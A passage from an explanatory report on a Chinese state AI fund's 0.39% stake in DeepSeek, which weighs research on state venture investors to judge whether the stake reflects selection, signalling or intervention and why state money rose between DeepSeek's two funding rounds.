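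Even those 5 points would be doubtful, because the AI fund did not choose its companies at random. It bought into DeepSeek when V4 was already running on Huawei's chips, and may have picked it partly for that reason. Moonshot is a poor comparison because the fund invested there in the same month. Because of the second round, any change after November could be due to the much larger sums from other state investors.

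A visible use of the vote would be easier to interpret. The AI fund might vote against a share issue, refuse to sign a written decision or ask a court to cancel one. Minutes of shareholders' meetings are private, so outsiders would probably learn of a vote or a refusal only from a leak or a prospectus, while a lawsuit would be more likely to become public.

The fund could also block a plan without a vote, if Liang dropped it because Guozhi objected. Attributing this to the stake would require evidence that Guozhi objected as a shareholder, and to something shareholders decide, such as a merger or a change to the articles. A call from the industry ministry about Nvidia orders would not be enough, even though the ministry co-founded the fund, because officials were already pressing DeepSeek about its chips in 2025.

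## Checking the stake against research on state investors

Economists have studied thousands of Chinese firms and funds with state investors, and their research offers evidence about how a state shareholder affects a company that DeepSeek's history alone can't provide. The findings apply to DeepSeek only to the extent that those firms resemble it. DeepSeek was already famous when the AI fund invested, could turn down money, and has a founder who outvotes everyone else.

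The research is easier to understand if three effects are kept separate: selection, signalling and intervention. Suppose that sales at Heron, the invented robot maker, double in the two years after the state fund buys its 1%. The fund may have picked Heron because large orders were already on the way, so sales would have doubled anyway (*selection*). A bank may have lent Heron the money for a new factory because it took the fund's purchase as a sign of official approval (*signalling*). Or the fund may have persuaded the founder to build robots for state hospitals (*intervention*). Sales double in all three cases, but the state influenced Heron's decisions only in the third.

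### Which firms state funds choose

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 1,863 Chinese government venture funds. Most of these funds put much of their money into other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers until it reached an operating company. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

The researchers judged a firm's quality by how many AI software products it had produced. At the time of investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced about three times as much software as firms chosen by government funds. By the end of 2023, output at the government-backed firms had grown by around 500%, faster than at the privately backed firms, which still had more in total. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. For example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 has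 grown by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 has grown by 400% but still has many more products.

The growth could come from good selection, help after the investment, or both, and Beraja and colleagues say they can't determine how government funds find promising firms. They also define an AI firm very broadly, as any company whose registered business description contains a term such as "big data" or "automation". About 1.4 million companies fit that definition, and few of them can have much in common with a developer of large models.

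A newer study, *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026), seems to contradict them. It examined 415,662 investments in all industries, including 107,109 by government funds, and found that government funds prefer more mature companies with larger registered capital. Both findings can be true, because an established maker of factory equipment may have plenty of capital and very little software. *Venture capital and its role in facilitating better development* (Yuan, 2025) offers a reason for this preference. Managers of state funds worry more about making mistakes than about missing a success, so they lean towards low-risk projects and mature companies.

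DeepSeek fits this cautious pattern better than that of a state fund backing a firm with a weak record. It was only three years old in June 2026, but its R1 model had made it famous and investors were competing to invest. Its registered capital would be a misleading measure here because it is tiny compared with the company's valuation.

In April 2025 Yuan proposed a special fund for projects that most investors doubt, and gave DeepSeek as an example. By the time the AI fund bought its shares, hardly anyone doubted DeepSeek, so the fund needed no special insight to choose it. If DeepSeek does well in the next few years, the obvious explanation will be that the fund chose a company that was already strong, rather than that its investment helped.

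### Whether private money follows the state's

Beraja and colleagues found 4,115 AI firms that had received both government and private venture money. The government invested first in about 71% of them. This is weak evidence of signalling, because government funds may invest at an earlier stage, and the figure leaves out government-backed firms that private investors never funded.

Private investors were much more likely to invest in a firm after a government fund had bought its shares directly than after the government fund's money had reached it through another fund. They seem to respond more to the government's choice of a firm than to its money. The difference was largest for firms that had produced little software, since outsiders had little other evidence to judge them by. The AI fund bought its DeepSeek stake directly, which is more visible than investing through another fund and less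 common, as only about a fifth of government funds' investments in AI firms were direct.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because officials may buy directly into firms they expect to benefit from a coming policy, and private investors may be following the policy.

Cheng and colleagues have a better test because it uses an event unrelated to any particular firm. A change to China's Budget Law took effect in January 2015 and made it harder for local governments to hand out subsidies. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies turned to venture investing instead. After the reform, government venture investment rose by 0.4% for each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate. Private venture investment rose in these cities too.

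For young firms, the researchers attribute the increase in private investment mainly to the government's willingness to invest alongside private funds, which value its vetting. For later-stage firms, the amount of private capital available mattered more. These results are for cities, so they can't show that a particular private investor followed a particular state fund. The reform also cut subsidies, and that cut may have had its own effects.

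At DeepSeek, private investors came before the state, the reverse of the usual order. Tencent and Alibaba were in talks by late April 2026, nearly two weeks before the first press reports of possible state investment. Unless they had private information about the state's plans, they were not following its lead. DeepSeek was also turning investors away, so official approval could add little to the amount it raised.

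Both studies suggest that the state's approval matters most when outsiders know little about a firm. Anyone could download and test DeepSeek's models, so the finding applies poorly to its private investors. It may apply better to other state investors, whose managers could defend investing by pointing out that the national fund had done the same.

### What private fund managers think of state money

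In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) asked whether private firms want state investors. In late 2019 they ran an experiment with Zero2IPO, a Chinese data company that also introduces fund managers to investors. Managers at 688 firms each rated 20 invented investor profiles on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the profiles at random, giving only some of the investors government ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

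The average rating was 6.4, and a government tie changed it as follows:

| Comparison | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Any government tie, all managers | −0.11 |
| Tie to the central government | −0.33 |
| Tie to a provincial government | −0.11 |
| Tie to a local government | +0.11, too uncertain to tell from zero |
| Any government tie, managers with no state owners | −0.17 |
| Any government tie, managers with state owners | +0.02, too uncertain to tell from zero |

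Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a government tie. The best-performing private firms disliked such ties most. In a 2021 follow-up survey answered by 361 of the firms, interference in investment decisions ranked as the main drawback of state investors and help from local governments as the main advantage.

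DeepSeek resembles the firms that liked state money least, since it was private, successful and dealing with a central government fund. Liang's formal position was also similar to that of the managers in the experiment, because he was a general partner choosing limited partners for Hangzhou Chengli. But those managers run investment funds and don't build products. Their dislike of state money was also mild, at a third of a point on a ten-point scale, and other advantages could easily outweigh it.

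If the result does carry over, it helps explain why Liang took nearly all the state's money in DeepSeek through a partnership without votes, which removes much of the danger of interference. The AI fund is an exception, but its vote is too small for it to interfere much. Some danger may remain even with the partnership, because Colonnelli and colleagues note that limited partners in China often influence decisions they are supposed to leave to the general partner.

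The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, with 312 investors rating invented fund managers. Having existing government investors raised a manager's rating the most, by 0.65 points against an average of 4.3, slightly more than a focus on specific industries did. The researchers assigned government investors to profiles at random, so selection can't explain this result. This is good evidence that investors value the state's presence, though some may have hoped for practical help, such as faster permits, rather than seeing it as a mark of quality.

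### The state as a minority shareholder

The political scientist Meg Rithmire, who has studied small state stakes with Hao Chen, gives the broadest account of them. In *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*, Rithmire (2021) told a US congressional commission how state funds had spread through private companies. When share prices collapsed in 2015, state funds bought so widely that they held shares in more than half of the companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. In 2019, two of these funds still had stakes in 1,175 companies, about half of them private.

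The state bought these shares to stop prices from falling and had no plan for most of the companies. The state can therefore hold a small stake in a company without having chosen it carefully or intervening in it. The AI fund's purchase was different, because the fund chose DeepSeek individually and DeepSeek had no share price to support.

Rithmire also describes state investors taking control of listed private firms, about ten a year from 2016. Most of these firms were in financial trouble or under heavy political pressure. Investors offered DeepSeek more money than it wanted, so these cases are weak evidence about its future.

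Her findings on the limits of state control are more relevant. The Communist Party appoints the heads of state companies and can replace them, but it cannot do the same with private founders and fund managers who receive state money. China Minsheng Investment Group, a private investment company with state backing, collapsed within a few years amid self-dealing and theft. Wuhan Hongxin obtained state support to build a chip factory and turned out to be a fraud. The state lost control of its money even in firms it had backed heavily, so a stake of less than half a percent gives it very little control over Liang.

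Rithmire calls a minority stake a "pathway for potential influence" and warns against treating it as proof of control. That is a sensible way to read the AI fund's stake, but her evidence is counts and case studies, with no comparison group. She said in 2021 that it was too early to know whether firms with a small state shareholder behave differently from other firms.

### What changes in a firm after the state buys in

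Researchers have since tried to measure such differences, mostly through patents and research spending, with conflicting results. Huang and Zhang found that private firms produced fewer ordinary patented inventions after the state bought in, while the number of novel ones barely changed. Feng and Meng (2025), in *The Influence of State-Owned Equity on the Ambidextrous Innovation Performance*, found more breakthroughs and more small improvements at private firms with state shareholders. The gains were larger in competitive industries and at fast-growing firms, conditions that seem closer to DeepSeek's. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State‐owned equity participation and corporate green innovation*, also report a positive effect, in their case on environmental inventions at listed private companies between 2009 and 2021.

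The size of the stake may explain some of the disagreement. According to *How State Ownership Affects Corporate R&D*, research spending rises with the state's share and then falls, so a minority stake is best. A small state share improves the conditions for investing in research, but a larger one interferes with running the firm.

Selection is a problem for all the favourable results, because the state may prefer firms that already invent more. SCCEI's *Reassessing the Role of State Ownership in China’s Economy* counts nearly 867,000 firms with at least some state ownership and finds higher growth and productivity in firms with both state and private owners. That pattern would also appear if state investors simply bought into better firms.

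These studies are not much use for predicting the effect of a 0.39% stake. If a 20% state holding raised a firm's research spending by 10%, and smaller holdings had proportionally smaller effects, the AI fund's holding would raise DeepSeek's spending by about 0.2%, far too little to detect. A veto could give a small stake a large effect, but a study that records only the size of shareholdings would miss it. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at a company that publishes its main models for anyone to use.

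Liang's control makes DeepSeek even harder to compare with other firms. A state investor with 5% of the votes may have a lot of influence in a firm where no one has a majority. An average across many firms would reflect that kind of influence, but the AI fund can't have it at DeepSeek.

### The rise in state money between the two rounds

State investors supplied 2% of DeepSeek's first round and 27% of its second. The AI fund became a shareholder between the two rounds, but this timing doesn't show that the fund caused the rise, because any of the three effects could have produced it.

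| Effect | How it could have raised the state's share | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Other state investors liked DeepSeek for the same reasons as the AI fund, such as its models and planned listing | Requests to invest that predate the AI fund's involvement |
| Signalling | The AI fund's presence reassured other state investors | Internal papers that give it as a reason to invest, or investors that declined in May and joined after July |
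| Intervention | Guozhi used the fund's position as a shareholder to press Liang to admit other state investors | Messages from Guozhi, or places for investors that DeepSeek had already refused |

The most important missing figure is how much state investors offered in each round, because very different offers could produce the same published shares. If they offered 30 billion yuan both times, and Liang accepted 1 billion in June and nearly all of it in the autumn, the state's interest in investing would not have changed, and the whole rise would come from Liang's greater need for money. If they offered 1 billion in June and 30 billion in the autumn, their interest would have grown greatly.

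Liang's need for money did grow. Excluding his own 20 billion yuan, private investment rose from about 30 billion in the first round to 77 billion in the second, so DeepSeek was seeking much more money from everyone. The first round's 2% is also too low a starting point because it omits the public money in CATL's and Monolith's funds.

State money is also hard to avoid in a large yuan round. Yuan reports that investors with full or partial state ownership supplied 77.8% of the money committed to new yuan funds in 2023 and 81.2% in the first half of 2024. These figures measure money going into funds, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of DeepSeek's rounds, but they make the 2% look more unusual than the 27%. A company that wants 105.5 billion yuan and accepts no dollars would probably raise a lot of state money even without the AI fund.

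In July 2026, the AI fund appeared in the company register, DeepSeek began preparing to list, and talks on the second round started. An investor that approached DeepSeek in August could have been responding to any of these, so the timing doesn't help to separate their effects.

Two of the larger state investors in DeepSeek's second round backed other model developers without the AI fund going first. China Mobile had backed Moonshot by May, two months before the AI fund did. Investors linked to China Life had joined StepFun's round in January, and the AI fund has no reported stake in StepFun. This is slight evidence against signalling, although the fund's presence may still have made DeepSeek an easier choice.

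Knowing when China Mobile and CITIC Securities first asked to invest would be more informative. If they asked before 6 May, when the press first reported possible state investment, they were probably not responding to the AI fund. If they asked later, all three explanations would remain possible.
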